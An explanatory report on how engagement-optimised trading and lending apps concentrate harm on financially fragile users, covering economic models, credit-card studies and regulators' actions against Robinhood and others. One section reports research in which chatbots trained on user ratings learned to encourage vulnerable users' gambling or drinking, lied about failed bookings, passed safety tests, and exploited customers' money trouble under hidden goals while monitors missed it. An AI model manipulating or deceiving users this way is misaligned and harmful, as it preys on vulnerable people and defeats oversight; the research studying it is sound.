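Chmiel (2025) points out in *70% of Prediction Market Traders Are Capital Donors, Matching CFD Losses* that the loss rate on Polymarket is similar to that on CFDs. Regulators outside the UK have found CFD loss rates close to the 65% to 89% that popular British apps publish. According to Patankar and Rath, 68% of Australian CFD customers lost money in the 2024 financial year, with total losses of more than A$458 million. An earlier review by the EU's markets regulator found that typically 74% to 89% of accounts lost money.

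These rates show only that losses are common. An account that lost £5 counts the same as one that lost £50,000, so two brokers can publish the same figure even if one broker's customers lose far more. The European regulator also found average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer. These averages do not show how many people lost more than they could afford.

In the British credit files, CFD users on high-feature apps had about the same median income as other users of those apps, and their portfolios were about twice as large. They were more likely than those other users to be in financial distress, but less likely than the general population. Most CFD customers are therefore not especially financially vulnerable, though some clearly are.

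### Repeat borrowers

For lending apps, the closest measure to trading losses is how often people borrow and how much they pay in fees. In *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt* (2025), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) matched loans from six large buy now, pay later (BNPL) firms with credit records. In 2022, 63% of borrowers had more than one BNPL loan at once at some point, and 20% averaged more than one new loan a month. People with low credit scores took out about 61% of the loans.

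Repeat borrowing is common, and BNPL lending is concentrated among people who are more likely to be financially fragile, but neither fact shows that the loans harm them. Borrowers defaulted on only about 2% of the loans, though that figure leaves out costs such as the overdraft and card charges that deHaan and colleagues studied.

The CFPB's *Developments in the Paycheck Advance Market* (2024) covers wage advances that workers get through their employers. The average user took 27 advances a year, or about one every two weeks, which suggests that many people use them as a regular part of their budget and not just for emergencies. At that rate, someone who pays a $4 fee each time would spend $108 a year, slightly more than the average advance of $106. These averages don't show how many people borrow far more often, and they don't cover apps that lend directly to workers.

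## Why tuning an app to average engagement concentrates harm

An A/B test on engagement measures how much activity a feature adds on average, but not which users added it or how much they lost as a result. If the users who respond most also lose the most from each extra trade or loan, a feature with a mild average effect can seriously harm a few people, even if nobody at the firm intends to.

### Average activity and average harm

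Let e be the extra activity that a feature causes in a user, such as the number of additional trades in a month. Let h be the harm that each of those trades does to the user, in pounds. The total harm to that user is e multiplied by h. If E stands for the average over all users, the average harm is:

E[eh] = E[e] × E[h] + Cov(e, h)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when users with a high e tend to have a high h, and negative when they tend to have a low h. It is the average across users of (e − average e) × (h − average h). The formula follows from multiplying out those brackets, so it holds for any group of users.

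An A/B test on trades measures only average engagement, E[e]. Even if an analyst also knew the average harm per trade across users, multiplying the two averages would give the wrong average harm per user unless the covariance between engagement and harm per trade were zero.

Suppose an app with 1,000 users adds a reminder to trade. Most users make one extra trade, which costs them 50p. Fifty fragile users make ten extra trades each, and each of those trades does £8 of harm because the losses lead to missed bills and overdraft fees.

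| | 950 ordinary users | 50 fragile users | All 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trades per user | 1 | 10 | 1.45 on average |
| Harm per extra trade | £0.50 | £8 | £0.875 on average |
| Total harm | £475 | £4,000 | £4,475 |

Multiplying the two averages gives harm of about £1.27 per user. The actual harm is £4.475 per user, and the £3.21 difference is the covariance. The fragile users make up 5% of the group and bear 89% of the harm, but the test would show only that trades rose by 1.45 per user.

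These numbers are invented, and real harm is rarely the same for every trade. The tenth losing trade probably harms a user more than the first, because the user has less money left. In that case h is the user's average harm per extra trade, and it rises with the number of trades, which makes a positive covariance more likely. The value of h can also be negative, as it is for someone who benefits from an extra loan.

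### One feature with unequal responses

Suppose the firm also tests a plainer reminder, which leads every user to make 1.3 extra trades and does about £1.14 of harm per user. If the firm picks the reminder with the higher average, it will choose the original, which produces 1.45 extra trades per user. The firm then gets 12% more extra trades than it would with the plainer reminder, but its users suffer nearly four times as much harm.

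Repeated testing could concentrate the harm further. Few features will get a cautious user to make ten more trades a month, but some might have that effect on an impulsive one. A firm that runs hundreds of tests and keeps whatever raises average engagement may end up with features that mainly increase trading by impulsive users.

An average can hide a group that responds differently. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a change to the home feed of Pinterest, an image-sharing site, improved the overall figures. Over a longer period, retention and engagement trended downwards among "non-core" users. The test measured activity, not harm, but Pinterest would have missed the decline if it had looked only at the overall result.

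### Sending messages to the people most likely to respond

Targeting can concentrate harm further. A firm can estimate uplift, the extra activity a message would cause in each user, from an earlier experiment in which software randomly chose who got a message. It trains one model to predict activity among people who got the message and another among people who didn't. For each user, it subtracts the second prediction from the first, then sends messages to the users with the largest differences.

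Suppose the firm in the example can send only 100 reminders. The table compares sending them at random with choosing recipients using two uplift models, one perfect and one that finds only half of the fragile users.

| How the firm chooses 100 users | Fragile users chosen | Extra trades | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (expected values) | 5 | 145 | £447.50 |
| Imperfect uplift model | 25 | 325 | £2,037.50 |
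| Perfect uplift model | 50 | 550 | £4,025 |

With the perfect model, trades and harm rise to 3.8 and nine times their random figures. Even the imperfect model more than quadruples the harm. Neither model needs data on income or debts, because each identifies fragile users by their strong response to reminders. To a manager looking at the results, the campaign would simply look more efficient.

### Profiting from customers' mistakes

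Some firms earn most from customers who use a product heavily or misjudge what it will cost them, so these firms have a reason to seek out such customers. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) analyse this in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* with a simplified bank account. Sophisticated customers correctly predict how much they will overdraw. Naive customers expect to overdraw by the same amount, but they mistime some payments and overdraw by $2 more, gaining nothing from the extra $2. The bank charges a fee for the account and another for each dollar overdrawn.

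Suppose half of a bank's customers are naive and half are sophisticated. If the bank can't tell them apart, its most profitable overdraft charge is $1 per dollar, and each naive customer ends up $2 worse off than without an account. If the bank can tell them apart, it stops charging sophisticated customers for overdrafts and charges naive ones $2 per dollar, so each naive customer loses $4. The bank's average profit per customer rises from $5.50 to $6, and naive customers' extra losses total twice the bank's extra profit. Sophisticated customers break even in both cases because the bank adjusts their account fee.

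This result depends on why people overdraw. If heavy users overdraw because they value the convenience, a bank that can identify them will cut their overdraft charge and collect more through the account fee. This increases the combined gain to the bank and its customers. Customers can therefore be treated better or worse when a bank has data on them, depending on whether the bank can use it to identify their preferences or their mistakes.

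Competition doesn't solve the problem, because people don't compare prices for something they don't expect to use. Banks that expect to earn overdraft charges from naive customers compete by cutting the account fee instead, which gives sophisticated customers a cheaper account.

In a related model of lending, firms lend more than is socially optimal to collect interest that naive borrowers don't expect to pay. When lenders can identify these borrowers, they overlend to them even more and overlend less to everyone else. The extra harm usually outweighs the improvement, because increasing a loan that is already too large does more harm than an equal reduction prevents.

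Heidhues and Kőszegi also describe cases in which identifying naive customers does not lower total welfare. A car dealer who sells useless rust-proofing will offer it to every buyer anyway, since only naive ones accept. With mobile phone plans, identifying naive customers perfectly raises total welfare, because careful customers no longer need to ration their calls to avoid extra charges. But naive customers can still lose in such cases, because a payment from customer to firm does not change total welfare.

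Some of the best evidence that firms behave this way comes from credit cards. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, analysed more than 1.3 million card offers that US households received by post between 1999 and 2016. They used software to extract the terms and record where each one appeared, its type size and the complexity of its language. More than 90% of the offers mentioned late fees, over-limit fees or penalty interest rates only on the back pages, while low introductory rates were almost always on the front.

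People with less education got more offers of this kind, even when the offers came from the same bank and the researchers allowed for income, credit score and age. People with graduate degrees got offers with 2% lower late fees and 4% lower over-limit fees than people who had not finished high school. They were also 11% less likely to be offered a low introductory rate, and their annual fees, which are easier to see in advance, were 11.7% higher. Letters to less-educated people also used simpler language on the front and more complex language on the back.

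Ru and Schoar see the hidden terms in card offers as a sign that banks were targeting inattention or short-sightedness. A customer short of money might rationally prefer a card with low costs now and higher costs later, but a bank trying to attract such customers would have no reason to hide the later costs. However, the differences in late fees are small, and the data cover offers rather than what people went on to pay.

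### When more engagement makes users worse off

Engagement can also mislead a firm that wants its users to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model of someone browsing a feed of posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. The researchers treat the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants.

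If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective side decides. The model has four quantities:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more.
- **W** is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
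- **p** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side. The researchers call this "moreishness".

The person wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, then gets stuck for another p/(1 − p). Their expected benefit and session length are therefore:

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away. The platform can observe session length but not benefit. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

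| p | Session length (items) | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Session length triples while the user's benefit falls to nothing, and then the user quits "cold turkey". Engagement figures don't help predict this, because they are highest just before the user leaves.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that maximising engagement is nearly the best thing a platform can do for its users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When more moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit may rise together at first and then diverge. A platform can also increase engagement by offering content that takes longer but is worth less, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

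In another version of the model, the platform chooses how many items to offer the user at once. More options increase the chance that the user will find something good, but also the chance that one will appeal to their impulsive side. Maximising engagement usually leads a platform to offer more options than is best for users. The researchers also found a case where it leads to too few, because a user who is wary of getting hooked may become pickier when given more options, and so consume less but enjoy it more. They conclude that the effects of maximising engagement are "unpredictable".

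The formula also shows how one design change can affect two people very differently. With the values in the table, raising p by 0.1 makes someone who starts at 0.1 consume an extra 0.14 unwanted items per session. Someone who starts at 0.7 consumes an extra 1.67, twelve times as many, and their benefit falls from 1.67 to zero. Each unwanted item harms both people equally, but most of the harm falls on the person who already found it hard to stop.

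People also differ in what else they could do with their time. As content becomes harder to stop consuming, those with better alternatives leave and those who remain have longer sessions. A platform that averages engagement only over active users would count this as an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also tracking how many people still choose to use the platform.

The model is about media, and the researchers did not test it with data. They also assume that people know how likely they are to get hooked. A trader who thinks the next session will be different may keep coming back long after the app has begun to do them more harm than good, and can lose money as well as time.

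### Language models trained on user feedback

Software can learn to single out vulnerable users without being told to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this in chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the best-rated sixteenth and fewer like the worst-rated sixteenth, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

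In one set of conversations, users asked for help with problems such as gambling, overspending and drinking. Some users, called "gameable", rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In one published example, a trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets.

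The chatbot could see a short description of each user, and gameable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or relied heavily on its advice. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people. When the descriptions and opening messages were identical, it could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Hiding information about vulnerability may therefore not prevent targeting, and may make it less accurate.

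After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard safety tests for flattery and toxic language, so the tests did not reveal the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the scores of other harmful versions but barely changed their behavior toward gameable users. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In a booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

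Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users so that the vulnerable ones rewarded harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when vulnerable users are also responsive ones, but it doesn't measure how often this is true of real people.

Later work suggests that the harm may also spread from a small group of users who reward it to everyone else. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own conversations with simulated users. When 10% of those users were biased, the model became more dishonest in general honesty tests.

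Targeting can also happen without further training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models the role of a company's customer assistant. They first checked which of two options each model recommended, then secretly told it to promote the other. In one scenario, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

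Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were given, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The researchers measured this by comparing each vulnerable customer with an otherwise identical one who stated the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. In the nine open-source models, the hidden goal raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for people short of money than for those with plenty. For people in distress, the difference was 6.7 points.

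Other results were less worrying. The models exploited users' lack of knowledge slightly less often than their knowledge, and whether users had anyone to talk to made no difference. GPT-5.4-mini exploited money trouble less often than financial comfort. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the hidden goal, so developers can evidently train models that do not behave this way.

Jiang and colleagues also built software to detect exploitative replies. On the open-source models, it missed 15% to 29% of those sent to vulnerable customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those sent to others, possibly because kind and exploitative replies often use the same words. A monitoring tool with good average accuracy can therefore still be less reliable for vulnerable customers, who need it most.

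The scenarios were artificial, and each contained only one reply. The researchers did not test whether customers would have followed the advice, but they cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people did. When advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective, the odds of people choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and people still rated the advisers as helpful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in experiments on finance, health and public policy in the US, the UK and India, how often a model's replies were manipulative did not reliably predict how well the manipulation worked. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to measure harm.

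Companies do train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of development over 15 months for a social chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the goals of engagement, safety and control over the chatbot's behaviour. In one round, the developers' model for predicting people's preferences rated the new version much higher, but engagement fell. The developers then limited how far later versions could be optimised for that model's ratings. This check helps when optimisation lowers engagement, but it would not catch a version that raised engagement by harming a few users.

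### Whether responsive users are also fragile

Measuring the covariance directly would take a randomised test of a real app feature, with the results linked to users' incomes, debts and losses. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the question.

The evidence is strongest for credit. In Malawi, people who borrowed after Airtel's message repaid less often than other borrowers. In the US, people with the lowest credit scores increased their borrowing most when their card limits rose. Ru and Schoar cite earlier research in which people who responded to inferior card offers already had poorer credit and later defaulted more often. Default is an imperfect measure of harm to the borrower, but in all three cases the people who responded seem to have been less able to afford the debt.

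The evidence on trading is mixed. Users with low financial literacy responded more strongly to some features of the FCA's mock app, and Heidhues and Kőszegi cite research in which people with less education or lower incomes made more investing mistakes. But users of the mock app who had low incomes or little financial resilience did not respond significantly more than others. Many people are either easy to influence or unable to afford a loss, but not both.

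Less-educated people got card offers with worse hidden terms, but among people with the same education, wealthier ones got higher late fees, and people with better credit scores got more offers with delayed costs. Banks that target inattentive customers are therefore not necessarily targeting poor ones. In the Nigerian loan trial, people with low credit scores may have gained more than others from borrowing. If so, prompts that reached them would have done more good than harm on average.

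The table therefore shows what happens when fragile users respond as much as others, or less. It changes only how the 1.45 average extra trades in the earlier example are divided, and the harm per trade stays the same.

| | Fragile users respond more | Everyone responds equally | Fragile users respond less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trades per ordinary user | 1 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Extra trades per fragile user | 10 | 1.45 | 0.5 |
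| Covariance | £3.21 | £0 | −£0.36 |
| Average harm per user | £4.48 | £1.27 | £0.91 |
| Share of harm borne by fragile users | 89% | 46% | 22% |
| Harm from 100 random messages | £447.50 | £126.88 | £91.25 |
| Harm from 100 messages targeted by uplift | £4,025 | £126.88 | £75 |

When the covariance is zero, fragile users still bear almost half of the harm because each trade hurts them more. Targeting makes no difference here because everyone responds equally. If responses varied but were unrelated to fragility, targeting would increase harm only in proportion to the extra trades.

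With negative covariance, targeting by uplift reduces harm. All the messages go to ordinary users, who make slightly more trades in total than a random group would. A firm that measures only average trades can't tell which of the three cases it is in, because all three produce the same A/B test result.

### Whether losing customers restrains firms

Firms lose future business or loan repayments when they ruin their customers, but this cost can be much smaller than the harm to the customer. Suppose a broker earns £3 a month from a fragile user who would otherwise stay for another two years, or £72 in total. Reminders lead this user to make ten extra trades a month, which earn the broker another £5 and do the user £80 of harm. If the reminders raise the chance that the user quits in a given month by 5 percentage points, the broker loses about £3.60 in expected future revenue, so the reminders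 are still profitable. At 10 points it loses £7.20, which is more than the extra trades earn. The harm to the user affects the broker's decision only through the chance of quitting.

The broker also has to notice the problem. A one-month test won't detect customers who quit in the third month, and in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement keeps rising until the user leaves. Firms that follow users for longer can do better, as Pinterest did. Even then, losing a few fragile users may hardly change the average if most users are slightly more active.

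Lenders have a stronger reason for caution, and Ru and Schoar found that they act on it. When US states increased unemployment insurance, people who lost their jobs became less likely to default. Card issuers then sent 18.9% more of their offers with low introductory rates, raised late fees by 2.7%, and moved late fees and penalty rates to the back pages, in smaller type. The changes were larger for people with less education.

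This suggests that fear of default had been holding issuers back, as defenders of the industry would expect. But that fear held them back less once customers could keep paying for longer.

Competition can weaken the restraint too. If one lender gives up its hidden fees, it has to charge more upfront, and customers who don't expect to pay the fees will prefer a rival that looks cheaper.

The restraint is probably strongest for a broker that earns interest on customers' savings and hopes to keep those customers for decades. It is weakest for a CFD provider that takes the other side of its customers' bets and so gains when they lose.

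## Regulators' actions on trading apps

A trading app can earn more from a fragile user's extra trades than it loses when that user quits, so regulators have tried to change what apps do. Some ban particular features or restrict conflicts of interest. Others hold firms responsible for how their customers fare, or limit the products that apps can sell. A rule that works for the typical customer may still do little for the few who could lose the most.

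### The Massachusetts case against Robinhood

In 2020 the Massachusetts securities regulator filed a complaint accusing Robinhood of using game-like features to attract inexperienced investors and letting them trade without proper screening. The case relied partly on a new state rule that makes brokers fiduciaries when they give investment advice, which means they must put the customer's interests first. Robinhood sued in 2021 to block the case, and a lower court ruled in its favour. In August 2023 the state's highest court upheld the regulator's power to make the rule and let the case proceed (Agency Checklists, 2024). The court did not decide whether Robinhood had broken the rule.

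The two sides settled five months later. According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), the median Robinhood customer was about 31 years old for part of the period it covers, and the median account held about $240. About half the customers had never invested before. Shortly before the first complaint, Massachusetts customers had 486,598 accounts worth $1.67 billion, an average of about $3,400 each. The median account balance covers customers everywhere, so it isn't strictly comparable to the Massachusetts average, but the gap suggests that most accounts were small and a few were large.

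The Division listed eight features and promotions. New customers who had just deposited money got a notification that began "Choosing stocks is hard" and linked to a list of the day's biggest price movers. Another notification linked to the 100 most popular stocks. Robinhood also offered new customers a free share and named Microsoft, Visa and Apple as possible prizes, though few would get one of those. Customers rubbed the screen as if scratching a lottery ticket to find out which share they had won. People waiting for a new cash management product could move up the queue by tapping a picture of a debit card up to 1,000 times a day.

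The table sets the main features beside what the order requires for Massachusetts customers and the evidence on similar features.

| Feature | What the order requires | Evidence on similar features |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of popular stocks | Robinhood may keep them but must disclose that they reflect its own data | A top-traded list in the OSC's mock app raised the listed stocks' share of trading from 44% to 50% |
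| Notifications linking to those lists | Permanent ban | Notifications about price moves in the FCA's mock app raised trading by 11% |
| Alerts about price changes in stocks a customer owns | No specific restriction | Moss estimated that Robinhood's alerts raised small investors' trading in a stock by about 25% for a short time |
| Confetti after a first trade | Permanent ban | Broihanne found no effect on risk-taking |
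| Scratch-off free share | Permanent ban on features like this that mimic games of chance | A prize draw in the FCA's mock app raised trading by 12% |
| Tapping to move up a waiting list | Permanent ban | No published trial seems to exist |

The bans only partly match the evidence. Robinhood can still send price alerts, which have some of the best field evidence of an effect on trading. Confetti is much easier to criticise, but the evidence against it is weaker. There is a case for treating the two differently, since an alert about a stock a customer owns can be useful, while confetti contains no information.

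Most of the bans covered features that Robinhood had already dropped. It had removed the confetti and the scratch-off cards by April 2021 and the two notifications by January 2022. The settlement stops it from bringing them back in Massachusetts. Robinhood also had to remove emojis from messages about a transaction.

### Robinhood's heaviest inexperienced traders

According to the Massachusetts Securities Division, more than 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day. Twenty-five of them made at least 15 trades a day and 125,790 in all, or about 5,000 each. Some averaged between 58 and 92 a day. Even if all 200 lived in Massachusetts, they would make up only about one in 2,400 accounts there, so they would barely affect the average across those accounts.

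The Division did not report whether these customers made or lost money, or whether any feature led them to trade so much. The bans apply equally to someone who trades 90 times a day and someone who trades twice a year, and the order does not require Robinhood to limit or even contact the heaviest traders.

One requirement did focus on people at higher risk. Robinhood had to hire an independent consultant to review its use of lists and other engagement practices with customers who reported little or no trading experience. It then had to adopt the consultant's recommendations if the Division found them acceptable.

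Customers' own reports are a weak way to identify inexperienced customers. The Division said Robinhood had approved options trading for customers under 21 who claimed more than three years of options experience, and for people it had rejected earlier, often only minutes before. Anyone who exaggerated their experience to get access to options would fall outside the group that the consultant had to consider.

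### What the settlement established

Robinhood settled for a fine of $7.5 million, about what it took in every 12 hours in the third quarter of 2026. It neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the law or that the allegations about its app features, options approvals and outages were true. But it admitted the facts about a 2021 data breach, which the settlement also covered.

A Robinhood spokesperson told InvestmentNews that the app was not and never had been "gamified," and that the order did not find that the features themselves had broken the rules or influenced customers for the worse. That reading of the order is largely fair. The Division faulted Robinhood for failing to supervise the features properly, and the violations it listed were unethical conduct and poor supervision. Despite the long court fight over the fiduciary rule, the Division did not find that Robinhood had breached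 it. But because the case ended in a settlement, no court tested whether the features were harmless.

Robinhood has paid more for older kinds of misconduct. In 2021 it agreed to pay $70 million in fines and restitution to settle a case brought by Finra, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, over misleading information, outages and improper approvals of options trading.

### The withdrawn US proposal

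In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, on the software that firms use to influence investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the rule aimed to stop firms from using such software to benefit themselves at investors' expense.

The SEC's withdrawn proposal would have required a broker to identify any tool that predicted or guided investors' behaviour and check whether it took the broker's own interests into account. If it did, the broker would have had to decide whether the tool put those interests ahead of the customer's. Stinson's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers* notes that firms would have had to "eliminate or neutralize" such conflicts, so telling customers about them would not have been enough.

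Suppose a broker's software picks the notification most likely to lead each customer to trade. More trades bring in more revenue, so the software favours the broker's interests. Under the proposal, the broker might have had to drop the software or train it for a different purpose, such as helping customers reach a savings goal they had set.

The proposal would have gone further than the SEC's existing conduct standard, Regulation Best Interest, which applies when a broker makes a recommendation. A broker can argue that a list of popular stocks or a price alert isn't a recommendation. The proposal covered a firm's interactions with investors more generally, so this argument would have mattered less.

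The proposed rule's breadth also drew the main objection. *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, in 401(k) Specialist, quotes the Insured Retirement Institute, a US trade group, as saying the rule would impose "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" on firms' use of technology. Retirement calculators also guide investors' behaviour, and a firm that had to review every such tool might drop some that help people. A narrower rule, covering only software that a firm tunes to increase trading volume or revenue, would have avoided some of these problems.

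The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. Swan and Appelman (2025) point out in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that any future rule would need a new proposal and another round of public comment. Stinson attributes the withdrawals to a shift in priorities under the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins.

Existing law still covers some conflicts of interest. IOSCO (2025), the international body for securities regulators, describes a case that the SEC settled with the broker Charles Schwab in 2022. Schwab had advertised automated portfolios with no advisory fee. The SEC alleged that Schwab kept enough of each portfolio in cash to guarantee revenue for an affiliated company, without telling customers about the conflict. But a broker whose software encourages frequent trading may have no similar undisclosed conflict, since its customers can read that it earns money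 from trades.

The withdrawn proposal might have protected vulnerable users without requiring anyone to identify them. A model that messages the people most likely to make extra trades would have needed review, whether or not those people were poor or in debt. But the test concerned whose interests the software served, not how harm was spread among customers, so a model tuned to customers' average satisfaction could have passed while serving a few of them badly.

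### The UK's Consumer Duty

The UK relies on a general duty instead of a list of banned features. Under the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has applied to products on sale, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. As Gathergood and colleagues explain, they must also act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA expects firms not to design features that exploit people's biases and to keep checking how their features affect customers.

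This lets the FCA object to a harmful feature that no rule mentions. For example, it might accept a leaderboard that rewards diversified investing but object to one that draws beginners into risky trades. The FCA also requires some delay or extra steps before people buy high-risk investments, which can make an app less convenient but can help customers reconsider.

The duty also covers customers who differ from the average. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, trading apps must design and test their services so that customers, including those with characteristics of vulnerability, can make well-informed decisions. If a firm knew that a reminder made most users trade slightly more but led a few to trade far too much, it could not defend the reminder by citing the average effect alone.

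The firm would first have to look for that minority, and it could not tell from clicks and trades alone whether anyone was in financial difficulty.

### The FCA's review of trading apps

In its 2025 review of 12 firms, the FCA examined how trading apps were meeting these obligations. It found no notifications or other engagement practices "being operated in a way likely to be harmful", and noted that customers could control what their notifications were about.

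The FCA's review does not mention any firm that had tested how its features affected customers, or explain how the FCA judged whether a feature was likely to be harmful. The FCA's own earlier experiment found that notifications can increase trading, and an app can appear to use them responsibly and still have that effect. The review's finding is therefore weak evidence that the features were harmless.

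Other accounts of firms' testing seem to conflict. By the end of 2022, none of the firms that Gathergood and colleagues asked had tested how these features affected trading and returns. The FCA later told IOSCO that some firms it had dealt with ran A/B tests of engagement practices and monitored the effects on investors' behaviour, while others ran no such tests. These may have been different firms, or the tests may have come later. A firm can also test whether people click or trade more without testing whether they end up worse off.

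The FCA found clearer weaknesses in how firms controlled access to risky products. Some firms had defined who a product was and wasn't for, using criteria such as experience, likely income and ability to bear losses. Others offered simple and high-risk investments side by side without defining the intended customers closely enough, so people could buy products that didn't suit them.

UK firms must also use appropriateness tests to check that customers understand certain risky products. Some firms drew difficult questions from several question banks, set high pass marks and made people wait before trying again. Customers could pass a few of the weaker tests without the necessary knowledge. The FCA suggested that firms compare the later trading of people who failed at first with that of people who passed. This could show whether the test identifies those at risk.

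Because a knowledge test does not show whether someone can afford to lose money, some firms checked that customers had enough income and assets before letting them take it. This check comes closer to protecting fragile users than most rules about notifications do, but it happens before the person starts trading. In the British account data, heavy trading was a much stronger sign of large losses than being behind on debts, and a firm can see heavy trading only once it begins.

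The FCA told IOSCO that it had also taken supervisory action where firms lacked the systems or information to spot and respond to customers' harmful behaviour. Some apps show customers their own trading patterns, gains and losses, which the FCA considers good practice. This may help customers who haven't noticed how much they are losing, but it is less likely to stop those who know and keep trading to win the money back.

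In a separate review of CFD providers, the FCA reported in November 2025 that it had found both good practice and significant areas for improvement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA multi-firm review* (2025). The review focused on whether customers got fair value. Fair charges help every customer, but those who use too much leverage can still lose heavily.

### What the Canadian review found

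Ontario's securities regulator, the OSC, had more concerns about current apps than the FCA did. In October 2025 it published the findings of a compliance review of online platforms, which were that some used engagement practices to drive further trading and some lacked adequate policies and procedures (OSC, 2025). The OSC told the firms its findings and what action they had to take.

The OSC's review covered crypto platforms and automated advisers as well as online brokers, according to Investment Executive's *OSC flags concerns with firms’ digital tactics*. That may be one reason the OSC objected to more than the FCA did. Mondaq's *OSC report on digital engagement practices* lists promotional or unsubstantiated claims in push notifications, rewards programmes and contests among the concerns. Wealth Professional's *OSC asks* reports that rewards, lists of trending assets and in-app games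 are now common on the platforms.

The OSC also found that some firms used similar methods to help customers. These firms tracked progress towards savings goals, sent reminders about account security and encouraged long-term investing. Banning all notifications or progress displays would therefore remove some useful ones. The OSC checked firms' compliance and looked for features that encouraged excessive or speculative trading, but it did not study which customers lost money.

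### The French test of 14 apps

France's financial markets regulator, the AMF, had the research firm Ipsos send mystery shoppers to 14 apps between November 2024 and January 2025 for its *Investing over mobile applications* (2025). The shoppers opened accounts and bought exchange-traded funds (funds that investors can trade like shares), as well as a fraction of a share where the app offered this. The AMF's *2024 Mobile Path Mystery Shopping Visits* (2025) describes the work as a qualitative study and not a supervisory inspection.

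Shoppers could open a deposit account in under five minutes on 12 of the 14 apps, and could buy an investment in fewer than ten clicks on most of the 14 (Chepkova, 2026, *AMF Finds Mobile Investing Apps Cut the Process to Under 10 Clicks*). This speed makes investing easier for people who would otherwise put it off, but it also leaves less time to reconsider.

Information about cost was less complete. Ten apps showed the charge for placing the investment and eight showed the fund's own fees, but only four estimated the total. All but one provided the fund's standard information document before the purchase. Some apps described derivatives as ETFs or fractional shares, which the AMF said was against the rules.

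One provider sent 17 marketing emails in 20 days, and another sent up to 20 notifications, 14 of them marketing. The AMF found that online banks linked to traditional French banks were more restrained than some independent online banks and investment platforms. Many of the less restrained firms are licensed in another EU country, so the AMF passed its findings to the regulators there.

If an app tailors messages to each user's behaviour, a mystery shopper who makes one or two purchases will see what a new customer sees, but not what the app sends to someone who trades every night or has just taken a large loss. Regulators could check for this tailoring by using accounts with different trading histories or by asking firms for their message logs. Without either, a test like the AMF's gives more evidence about ordinary use than about how apps treat the most exposed users.

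### International guidance

In May 2025 IOSCO set out ten good practices that its members could consider. It recommends that firms test whether an engagement practice serves the customer's best interest, and that they avoid using such practices to increase trading volume and fees without regard to customers. It also recommends that firms match the products they promote to a customer's knowledge, goals and appetite for risk, and monitor complaints.

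Eight of the ten practices apply wholly or mainly to features that firms use for investment advice or recommendations. A notification that a share has risen 5% may not count as either, even if it leads thousands of people to trade. The guidance is also optional, so its effect depends on how each country's regulator uses it.

Matching promotions to individual customers could protect people who differ from the average, but firms can interpret "risk profile" narrowly, as tolerance for risk. A person who enjoys taking risks may still be unable to afford the losses. IOSCO notes in one place that investors can suffer losses beyond their financial capacity as well as their tolerance for risk.

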